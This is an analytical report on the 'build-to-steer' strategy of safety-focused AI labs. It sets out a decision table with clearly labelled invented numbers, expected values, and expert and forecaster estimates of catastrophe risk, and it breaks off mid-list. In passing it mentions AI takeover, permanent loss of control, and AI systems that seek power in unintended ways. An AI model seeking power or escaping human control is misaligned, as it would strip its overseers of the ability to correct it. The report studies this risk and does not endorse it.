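# Should safety-focused AI labs stay at the frontier? Judging the strategy without reliable probabilities

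## The strategy and the uncertainty it faces

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome from which humanity does not recover, such as extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Leaders at some of these companies defend building the systems anyway by arguing that powerful AI is coming whatever any single company does, so it is better for careful developers to be among those who build it and to steer the field from there. The companies have no shared name for this plan, which is called the "build-to-steer strategy" here and means building frontier AI in order to influence how safely the whole field develops. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. A safety-focused lab is a developer that gives reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason for existing.

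Whether the strategy is wise depends partly on facts, such as whether rivals copy a careful lab's practices. It also depends on how to choose when nobody can give a reliable probability of catastrophe. Economists and decision theorists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it.

### The labs' own statements

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It also explains why the company builds AI while believing that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather see safety-focused labs at the frontier than "cede that ground" to companies that care less about safety.

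The argument depends on two assumptions besides its "if". The first is that if a safety-focused lab withdrew, a less careful developer would take its place, rather than the field simply slowing down. The second is that being at the frontier gives the lab some influence over everyone else. According to Askell and colleagues, this influence comes from commercial success, which lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more weight in policy and industry norms. A lab that follows this strategy therefore has to win customers in a fast, crowded market to pursue its safety mission.

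The case for doing safety research on frontier models in particular is older. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the company allowed that researchers might in principle learn enough from smaller models, and then gave four reasons for thinking that they cannot:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers may get nowhere on them without such systems.
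- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a set of written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws.
- Researchers worry mainly about future models, so they need to see how safety methods and the models themselves change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

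These reasons do not all justify staying equally close to the frontier. A lab somewhat behind can still use a method that requires models above a certain size, but a few years later, once its own models are that large. If a danger first appears in the most capable systems, however, that lab would encounter it only after its rivals had.

All four are also reasons for having access to frontier models, which doesn't require building them. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was that the research needs an institution that can work with large models, puts safety first, and knows how to get new safety findings into real systems quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as part of a wider proposal to slow development. Outsiders can evidently do some of this work, though only where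 a builder gives them access.

OpenAI reached a similar view earlier, in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that to deal effectively with the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

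In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, believing this to be "the only way for us to be at the frontier" and to influence AGI's impacts. He now gives much the same reason for directing OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the same essay, he says that greatly accelerating the research is not the right thing for the research community to do together, and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. He can sincerely hold both positions, but together they show a drawback of the strategy. A lab committed to staying at the frontier has to pursue whatever approach currently keeps it there, even one it would prefer everyone pursued more slowly.

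OpenAI also makes the frontier-access argument. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. *Built for broad benefit* adds a newer reason: OpenAI expects to need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. If so, the frontier model is a research tool as well as an object of study, and a lab that falls behind has a weaker tool. But safety work and capability work can be hard to tell apart. Pachocki's example of useful alignment progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He notes that it was also key to training the early AI assistants. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the AI safety community often argues over whether the technique "really" was safety research,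 and said that it was.

At Google DeepMind, the argument appears only in part. Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, told Axios (2025) that "powerful agentic systems are going to be built" because they will be more useful, which is close to the premise that AI is coming regardless. But in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls for a standards body that would test frontier models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. He does not argue there that the world is safer because his own lab is in front. Hassabis left the post in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

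### Competing to lead or staying close

Staying "at the frontier" can mean two different plans. In the strong version of the strategy, a safety-focused lab competes to have the most capable models. In the weak version, it stays close enough to study the systems that worry it and to influence how the field behaves, without trying to be first.

Anthropic's 2023 statement mostly supports the weak version. The company feared that excessive caution would leave safety-conscious researchers working only on systems "far behind the frontier". It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. OpenAI's Charter sounds more like the strong version because it refers to technical leadership. But if a safety-conscious project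 that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) restates Anthropic's strategy in a way that bears directly on the choice between these versions. Amodei calls the central mechanism the race to the top, in which, he claims, one lab's safety practices push its rivals to match them. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He argues that a lab shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces then spread them. His main illustration is hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in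 the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and the wider record is a separate question.

Amodei then says that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward more strongly, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

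The strong version gives a lab more influence than the weak version but also causes more acceleration. Which is better depends on how steeply each effect rises as a lab nears the front. If rivals and governments listen to any lab with competitive models, but only the leader's releases set off a scramble to catch up, the weak version would get most of the influence with much less acceleration. If rivals copy only the leader, and the field would race about as hard without it, the strong version looks better. Amodei thinks Anthropic's track record, including its mistakes, validates the overall strategy, but he does not separate the two effects or estimate the size of either.

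### The case against

Opponents of the strategy reply that a careful lab still adds to the competition. It hires scarce researchers, raises money and releases models that its rivals then have to beat, which leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe. It may also make the race respectable, because recruits, investors and politicians can more easily conclude that building the technology is responsible if people who fear a catastrophe are willing to build it. Opponents also dispute the premise that powerful AI is coming "regardless". That is less clear if each careful lab builds because it expects the others to, since the labs' own decisions then help bring it about. Amodei grants that such a lab speeds up development, and Hassabis writes that competition is advancing the frontier faster than anyone's understanding of it. Amodei claims that the net effect is still good, and that a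 company run on Anthropic's principles can reduce the overall risk from AI, whereas his opponents think such a company increases it.

### What a calculated bet needs

The standard way to judge a bet is by its expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a ticket pays 100 dollars if a blindfolded player draws red and nothing otherwise. The ticket's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars, so it is a good buy at 40 dollars and a bad one at 60, at least for someone who can play many times and afford to lose. The player doesn't know which ball will come out but does know the odds, a situation economists call risk.

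A second urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. The ticket pays the same prizes. Its expected value is 30 dollars if the urn holds 30 red balls and 80 dollars if it holds 80, but the player can't calculate it without knowing the number. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which the player can list the outcomes but cannot justify a probability for them. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

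Nothing favours either colour in the second urn, so a player might naturally call it fifty-fifty too. That may be a reasonable way to bet, but it treats two different states of knowledge as the same. Many people would prefer a ticket on the first urn whichever colour pays, and no single probability can represent that preference. If *p* is the player's probability of drawing red from the second urn, preferring the first urn when red pays requires *p* to be below one half. Preferring it when black pays requires 1 − *p* to be below one half as well, and both cannot be true. Decision theorists disagree about whether these people are making a mistake or one number does not capture what they know.

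Real decisions usually involve more uncertainty than the second urn. Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that psychologists have often studied reasoning with urns and decks of cards because such tasks have exact answers, and that critics doubt whether complex real problems can be reduced to that form. Deep uncertainty is the wider case in which the models, probabilities or values are unknown or disputed, as if the players could not agree on what was in the urn or whether the prize was worth having.

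Suppose, for simplicity, that only catastrophe matters. To judge the build-to-steer strategy, the lab then has to compare two missing numbers, the probability of catastrophe if it builds and the probability if it stays out. As an invented example, say the probability is 10 per cent if the lab stays out. If the lab builds, and its influence on the field lowers the probability by 2 percentage points while the acceleration it causes raises it by 1, the total is 9 per cent and building is the better choice. If the acceleration adds 3 points instead, the total is 11 per cent and building is the worse choice.

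The verdict would be the same with a different starting figure, such as 40 per cent, so the lab does not strictly need to know how dangerous AI is overall. It needs to know what difference its own presence makes to the danger, which may be harder to find out. That difference depends on two opposing effects in a history that will happen only once, and a small error in estimating either effect can reverse the answer.

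The labs' documents do not contain these figures. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic kind, existing methods are largely enough to make AI safe. In the intermediate kind, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic kind, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. The company explained what it would do in each, including sounding the alarm in the pessimistic case, but assigned no probabilities. It said only that a wide range of scenarios was plausible, and that developers should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until they have enough evidence that it is not.

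In his 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. That is a fair correction, and it is why the comparison above uses two probabilities instead of one. But someone still has to estimate a probability that depends on the lab's choices. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small" but doesn't say how small.

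"Calculated bet" may just mean a gamble that someone has thought about carefully. In that case the person making it needs some other rule for deciding, and uncertainty alone does not provide one. Hassabis writes that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen", that even the experts disagree, and that cautious optimism is therefore the correct strategy. Someone who wants development to stop could accept the same premise and draw the opposite conclusion.

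To find out what does follow, this report starts with a table of options and outcomes, using invented numbers, to see which option has the highest expected value. It then examines whether anyone can put a defensible number on catastrophe and how careful labs have affected their rivals so far. Finally, it applies methods to the same table that don't require exact probabilities: worst-case and regret rules, ranges of probabilities, tests of how wrong the estimates can be, game theory, and stopping conditions that a lab fixes in advance.

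## Setting out the options, the possible worlds and the expected values

A decision table has a row for each option, a column for each way the world might be, and a score in each cell for how well that option turns out in that world. Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the standard version in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The decision maker lists the available options and the "states of nature", or possible worlds, which are the ways that the facts outside the lab's control might be. The decision maker then chooses a way to score each option in each world. One of these worlds is the true one, but the decision maker doesn't know which.

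The worlds cover only what the lab cannot control. Whether a catastrophe happens depends partly on what the lab does, so its probability belongs in the cells, and "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" should not be columns.

### From three scenarios to four worlds

The three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views* are a natural starting point because no lab can choose which one is true. They lie on a spectrum of how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, the main remaining risks are misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries, and Anthropic wrote that the stakes of its actions would be much lower. In the intermediate scenarios, its main contribution would be finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. These scenarios range from "medium-easy", where improving existing methods achieves a lot, to "medium-hard", where the best hope is to reverse-engineer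 what happens inside the models. In the pessimistic scenarios, the company would gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A lab therefore can't infer from its current models' good behavior that it is in an easy world.

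The scenarios leave out whether the lab's presence changes how fast everyone else moves. Anthropic did see the danger. In the same document it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But the scenarios differ only in how hard safety is. In the intermediate ones the omission matters a great deal, because a large scientific effort can prevent a catastrophe only if it finishes in time, and a careful lab may add to the effort while shortening the time. Splitting the intermediate scenario in two gives four worlds:

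- Easy: ordinary safety methods work, whoever builds the AI.
- Effort: powerful AI arrives on the same date whether or not the lab builds, and the lab's methods reduce the risk everywhere because other developers adopt them.
- Time: making AI safe takes longer than the race allows, and another lab at the frontier shortens the race further.
- Hard: nobody can make AI safe in time, and only a general halt helps.

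Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to offer one explanation of how an extra lab could shorten the race. Each lab keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of commercial leadership, but counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds. An extra lab shrinks that share and adds a rival for the prize, so every lab has more reason to hurry. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two labs, the model gives a period of 27.7 months and a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. The figures are 18 months and 75 per cent with three labs, and 14.6 months and 81 per cent with four.

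Gan took the three-lab figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the others from them, so these figures are not forecasts. The model fixes every lab's safety research at 5 per cent of its computing power, so no lab is more careful than another and good practice cannot spread. It describes how Time might work but leaves out the mechanism of Effort.

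The boundary between Time and Hard depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario in which a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent and can allow a year's delay before a rival catches up. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that limit. At the productivity assumed in the scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If the research were half as productive, the lab would need about 34 months, and a year's delay would not be enough. As Gan points out, nobody has measured this productivity, so we don't know how much a year would reduce the risk.

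### The table

In this example, a safety-focused lab can compete to have the most capable models (Lead), build frontier models but stay behind the leaders (Follow), or do safety research and advocacy without building frontier models (Abstain). Lead and Follow correspond to the strong and weak versions of the build-to-steer strategy.

Each entry below is the chance in 100 of avoiding catastrophe. All twelve numbers are inventions, chosen to show how the reasoning works.

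| Option | Easy | Effort | Time | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 98 | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Follow | 97 | 62 | 45 | 8 |
| Abstain | 95 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

In Easy, the lab's choice hardly matters. In Effort, Lead scores 25 points more than Abstain because the lab's methods spread to everyone and its presence doesn't shorten the time available. Follow scores 17 points more than Abstain. In Time, Lead scores 30 points less than Abstain because the lab's models and spending speed up its rivals. Follow scores 15 points less than Abstain.

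These figures assume that a lab somewhat behind the frontier has about two thirds of the leader's good influence but does half as much damage to the timetable. The 62 is too high if rivals copy only the leader, and the 45 is too low if only the leader's releases prompt rivals to rush.

In Hard, Abstain scores highest because a lab with no frontier models to sell can press for a halt without an obvious conflict of interest. This is debatable, because Anthropic argued in 2023 that compelling evidence of danger would probably have to come from large models, which suggests that a lab building them could make the better case for a halt. But the scores in Hard are all so low that reversing their order would make little difference to the results below.

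### Expected values and break-even probabilities

The expected value of option *c* is the sum, over all worlds *s*, of π(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*), where π(*s*) is the probability of world *s* and *w*(*c*, *s*) is the table entry for option *c* in world *s*.

If each world has a probability of one quarter, Lead has an expected value of (98 + 70 + 30 + 5) ÷ 4 = 50.75. Follow has 53 and Abstain has 52.5, so Follow is best by half a point.

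If every world gets equal weight, the expected values depend on how the analyst divides up the worlds. An analyst might split Time into two worlds, one where the lab mainly speeds up domestic rivals and one where it mainly speeds up foreign ones, and use the same entries for both. With five equally likely worlds, the expected values are 46.6 for Lead, 51.4 for Follow and 54 for Abstain. Abstain is now the best option, although the analyst has learned nothing new about AI.

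It is more useful to leave the most disputed probability open. Let Easy have a probability of 0.2 and Hard 0.1, and let *p* be the probability of Effort. Time then has the remaining 0.7 − *p*. The expected value of Lead is

0.2 × 98 + *p* × 70 + (0.7 − *p*) × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 41.1 + 40*p*.

The same calculation gives 51.7 + 17*p* for Follow and 62 − 15*p* for Abstain. As Effort becomes more likely, Lead improves quickly, Follow improves slowly and Abstain gets worse.

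| Option | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 49.1 | 57.1 | 65.1 |
| Follow | 55.1 | 58.5 | 61.9 |
| Abstain | 59.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

A break-even probability is the one at which two options have equal expected value. For Follow and Abstain, 51.7 + 17*p* = 62 − 15*p* gives *p* = 10.3 ÷ 32, or about 0.32. For Lead and Follow, 41.1 + 40*p* = 51.7 + 17*p* gives *p* = 10.6 ÷ 23, or about 0.46. Abstain is therefore best when *p* is below about 0.32, and Follow is best between about 0.32 and 0.46. Lead is best only when *p* is above about 0.46, which means Effort must be nearly twice as likely as Time.

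The range in which Follow is best comes from the assumption that influence falls more slowly than harm as a lab drops back. If Follow's score in Effort were 57.5, halfway between the other two options' scores, it would be best only when *p* was between about 0.375 and 0.385. A lab that defends staying close to the frontier without leading it therefore needs some reason to think its rivals will pay attention to a lab in second or third place.

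The overall chance of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", matters much less to the choice than the odds of Effort against Time. Suppose two advisers accept the table and the fixed probabilities for Easy and Hard. One thinks *p* is 0.5 and recommends Lead, while the other thinks *p* is 0.06 and recommends Abstain. Each calculates an expected value of 61.1 for the option they recommend, so both put the chance of catastrophe at 38.9 per cent if the lab follows their advice.

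People can also disagree widely about the danger but agree about what to do. Suppose Effort, Time and Easy each have a probability of 0.3, and Hard has 0.1. Follow then has an expected value of 62, Abstain 61 and Lead 59.9. Swapping the probabilities of Easy and Hard lowers these to 44.2, 44 and 41.3. The chance of catastrophe under Follow rises from 38 per cent to nearly 56 per cent, but the options stay in the same order. A large enough shift towards Hard would eventually make Abstain best, because it does slightly better than the other options in that world. But moving just 0.1 of probability from Effort to Time lowers Lead's expected value relative to Abstain's by 5.5 points, while moving it from Easy to Hard lowers it by only 0.8.

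A lab that wants to defend its strategy should therefore say how likely it thinks each of these two worlds is, although it is hard to know whether anyone can estimate *p*.

### Dominated options

A decision maker can rule out some options without any probabilities. Dominitz and Manski call an option weakly dominated if another does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. Almost all researchers agree that a decision maker should discard such options first. Choosing among the remaining options is harder, and Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable methods for doing so but no single best one.

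Suppose the lab considered competing for the front while keeping its safety methods secret. This option might score 98 in Easy, 50 in Effort, 30 in Time and 5 in Hard. It does no better than Lead in any world, and it does worse in Effort because nobody else can adopt the methods. The lab can reject this option without deciding how likely Effort is, as long as Effort might be the true world.

None of the three original options is dominated. Lead scores highest in Easy and Effort, and Abstain scores highest in Time and Hard. Follow never scores highest, but it beats Lead in Time and Hard and beats Abstain in Easy and Effort. Tossing a coin between Lead and Abstain gives average scores of 96.5, 57.5, 45 and 7.5, which equal Follow's in Time and are lower in the other three worlds.

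### Comparing building with doing nothing

A lab can make building look better than it is by comparing it only with doing nothing. If we give doing nothing invented values of 95, 35, 55 and 5 in the four possible worlds, its expected value with equal weights is 47.5, below Lead's 50.75. But Lead has the lowest expected value of the three options in the original table. Doing nothing is a poor comparison because Abstain weakly dominates it. People who don't build frontier models can still develop safety methods, test other companies' systems and argue for regulation.

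A similar problem arises when the only choice is between building now and never building. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with that choice for AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom, a philosopher, supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit is so high because the assumed new lifespan is so long. If a successful launch raised the average time left only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

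Bostrom then adds the option of delaying launch while safety research lowers the risk. Launching immediately may be better than never launching but worse than launching a few years later. When the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually still best. At higher risks the best delay is longer, though in most cases it is under ten years. The best delay is short both when safety research is very fast, since the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, since waiting achieves little. A lab likewise has to decide not only whether to build, but also how fast to build, how close to stay to the leaders and what would make it stop.

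### Treating "coming regardless" as a fact

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues put an "if" before the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless. Amodei stated much the same claim as a fact in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and wrote that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast".

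The claim may mean that powerful AI will arrive eventually, or that it will arrive on the same date whatever the lab does. Eventual arrival is compatible with both Effort and Time. Telling them apart requires the date, which the word "nearly" leaves open. If the other labs would take six months longer, and safety research needed those six months, the lab is in Time and its decision to build could be disastrous.

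Someone who is sure that the date is fixed has removed Time from the table. If they are also sure that the safety problem can be solved, they have removed Hard as well. In the two remaining worlds, Lead scores higher than Follow, and Follow scores higher than Abstain, so Lead dominates and the case for it seems to need no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski warn that a decision maker who considers too few possible worlds will discard options that are not really dominated. They call a strong belief without a credible basis "incredible certitude". Opponents of the strategy can make the same mistake. Someone who is certain that AI is dangerous and that careful labs only accelerate it has removed Easy and Effort, and Abstain then dominates.

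The comparison should include every world that the evidence leaves open, and no others. If it included enough far-fetched worlds, every option would be best in at least one of them, and the lab could not rule out any option.

The evidence does leave open a slower pace of development. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he still called stopping or pausing infeasible, so his position seems to be that the world can slow AI down but cannot halt it. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. From outside the industry, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future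 is inevitable", because regulation changes what markets reward. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop. It finds that racing, pacing or both can be stable depending on the danger, so each firm's speed depends partly on the other's choices.

Most of this evidence concerns what governments or several labs could do together. A binding agreement might slow the field even if one lab's absence would not, and whether Effort or Time is the true world for a lab depends only on the effect of that lab's absence. The evidence is a good reason to keep Time in the table, but it does not show that Time is the true world.

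### Leaving out everything except survival

The entries measure only the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They leave out cured diseases, the deaths of people waiting for cures, and authoritarian control of the technology, unless that control is permanent enough to count as a catastrophe. Amodei considers both lost benefits and authoritarian control serious downsides of not building. The table can include them, but each affects different entries.

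Multiplying each chance of survival by the value of the future that would follow includes the benefits of AI in the scores. In Easy, Lead's score would rise because AI would arrive sooner, and the chances of survival are so similar that the benefits could easily decide which option scores highest. Anthropic expected that in an optimistic scenario its safety work would probably speed up the beneficial uses of AI. In Effort, the arrival date is fixed by definition, so the lab cannot bring the benefits forward by building. In Time, Abstain's score would fall somewhat, because the delay that makes AI safer also postpones its benefits. In Hard, people survive only if there is a general halt, so every option loses most of the benefits of advanced AI.

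Deaths are the most urgent harm from delay. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, a little under 1 per cent of everyone alive. If safe AI would prevent all of them, even someone who cared only about people now alive should accept a year's delay in Time, where Abstain raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points compared with Lead. The delay would have to last for decades to cancel that advantage. But if it raised the chance of survival by only one point, two years of deaths could cancel the gain.

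The result also depends on whose lives count. If future generations matter, extinction is far worse than the loss of everyone now alive, and a long delay becomes easier to justify. Bostrom's 2026 calculations deliberately leave future generations out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not defend this stance as correct, all things considered, but he thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more plausible view.

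Authoritarian control would change the table differently. In Easy, anyone can build AI that does what its owner wants, so who owns it may matter more than any remaining safety problem. If the lab's absence would help a dictatorship build such AI first, Abstain's score should fall sharply in Easy. It might also fall in Time, where a slower race among democratic labs gives authoritarian states a chance to catch up. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. But when one lab abstains, its domestic rivals keep building, so Abstain's score should fall less than if a whole country stopped. A leading lab may also help foreign rivals by giving them better models to copy or steal.

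Suppose these considerations lower the value of Abstain by 5 points in every world and leave the other options unchanged. Abstain is then best only if the probability of Effort is below about 0.17, rather than about 0.32. If they lower it by more than 10.3 points, Abstain is never best. In both cases the break-even point between Follow and Lead stays at about 0.46, so fear of authoritarian control strengthens the case for building but not for being first. To justify Lead on these grounds, a lab would have to show that staying a little behind its domestic rivals would itself help an authoritarian state win.

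## Whether the chance of catastrophe can be given a number

The break-even points in the worked example help only someone who can say how likely Effort is compared with Time. Researchers have mostly asked experts the simpler question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all. The answers are a good test of how well anyone can estimate the probability of such events.

### The estimates so far

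In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean well above the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, could cite no more recent large expert survey in early 2026.

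A year before that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the experts put the risks much higher than the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

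The newest panel figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for separate forecasts under slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
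|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
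| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |

Some individual judgements are far more alarming. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. The 2026 panel's median estimate of the chance of a mass-death catastrophe by 2030 was 1 per cent, even with rapid progress. The two judgements are hard to compare because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and "high" might mean 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

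Kauk also put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a much narrower spread than the researchers'. This agreement adds little evidence because the models were trained on human writing, probably including the surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

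### Different outcomes and different wordings

Some of the disagreement in the table arises because the estimates are for different outcomes. Superforecasters thought the death of a tenth of humanity was more than five times as likely as near-extinction. Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

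A headline can easily leave out such a threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. A news report, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*, explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That death threshold is far lower than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

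None of the mass-death questions exactly covers the catastrophe at issue here, an outcome from which humanity does not recover. The 2026 panel's definition includes a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, even if the survivors later rebuilt, but excludes a peaceful, permanent loss of control over AI. The risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than the panel's figures.

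The wording of a question can affect forecasts of the same outcome, though small changes seem to do little. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* on its survey method that it used four versions of its question about extinction or similar outcomes in 2023. The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the fourth. Larger changes in wording had larger effects on the same researchers' forecasts of when AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long gap between answers to two such closely related questions.

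The format of the answer had the largest effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates alongside its tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. The institute then showed the same group some example probabilities, including the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered these answers, and a scale from 0 to 100 may have raised the earlier ones. Experts are probably harder to sway because they have usually thought about the question before. But a commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suspects that most AI researchers will also give a number when asked, even if they hold no belief that a probability describes well.

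People may also follow different conventions when they report a belief. The forum post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* contrasts people who report what their own model of the future implies with people who first adjust for unknown flaws in it. Someone who sees almost no path to survival might put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent under the first convention, and at 50 or even 10 per cent under the second. Two people could therefore give very different numbers while agreeing about everything that is likely to happen with AI.

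Survey designers also make this kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the institute's current panel, presented one result as a probability when the panellists had been predicting other people's answers. The institute reworded the result after readers found the error.

### Past cases and track records

An insurer can set a price for fire insurance on a house because it has records of many similar houses, some of which burned. Statisticians call such a group of comparable cases a reference class. Advanced AI has no obvious reference class. No new technology has ended humanity, which suggests a tiny risk, although nobody would be alive to record it if one had. When one species has met a far more capable one, the weaker has often done badly, which suggests a large risk. The estimate depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses, and there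 is no way to tell from past cases which choice is right.

Forecasters can try to get around this by dividing the question. In a forum discussion about nuclear war, Rosenberg, one of the tournament's organisers, and a colleague argued that breaking a problem into pieces brings it closer to what Knight called risk. Hadshar lists an AI estimate of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities:

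- 65 per cent that building advanced, strategically planning AI systems will become possible and affordable by 2070.
- 80 per cent that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- 40 per cent that systems which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive systems which do.
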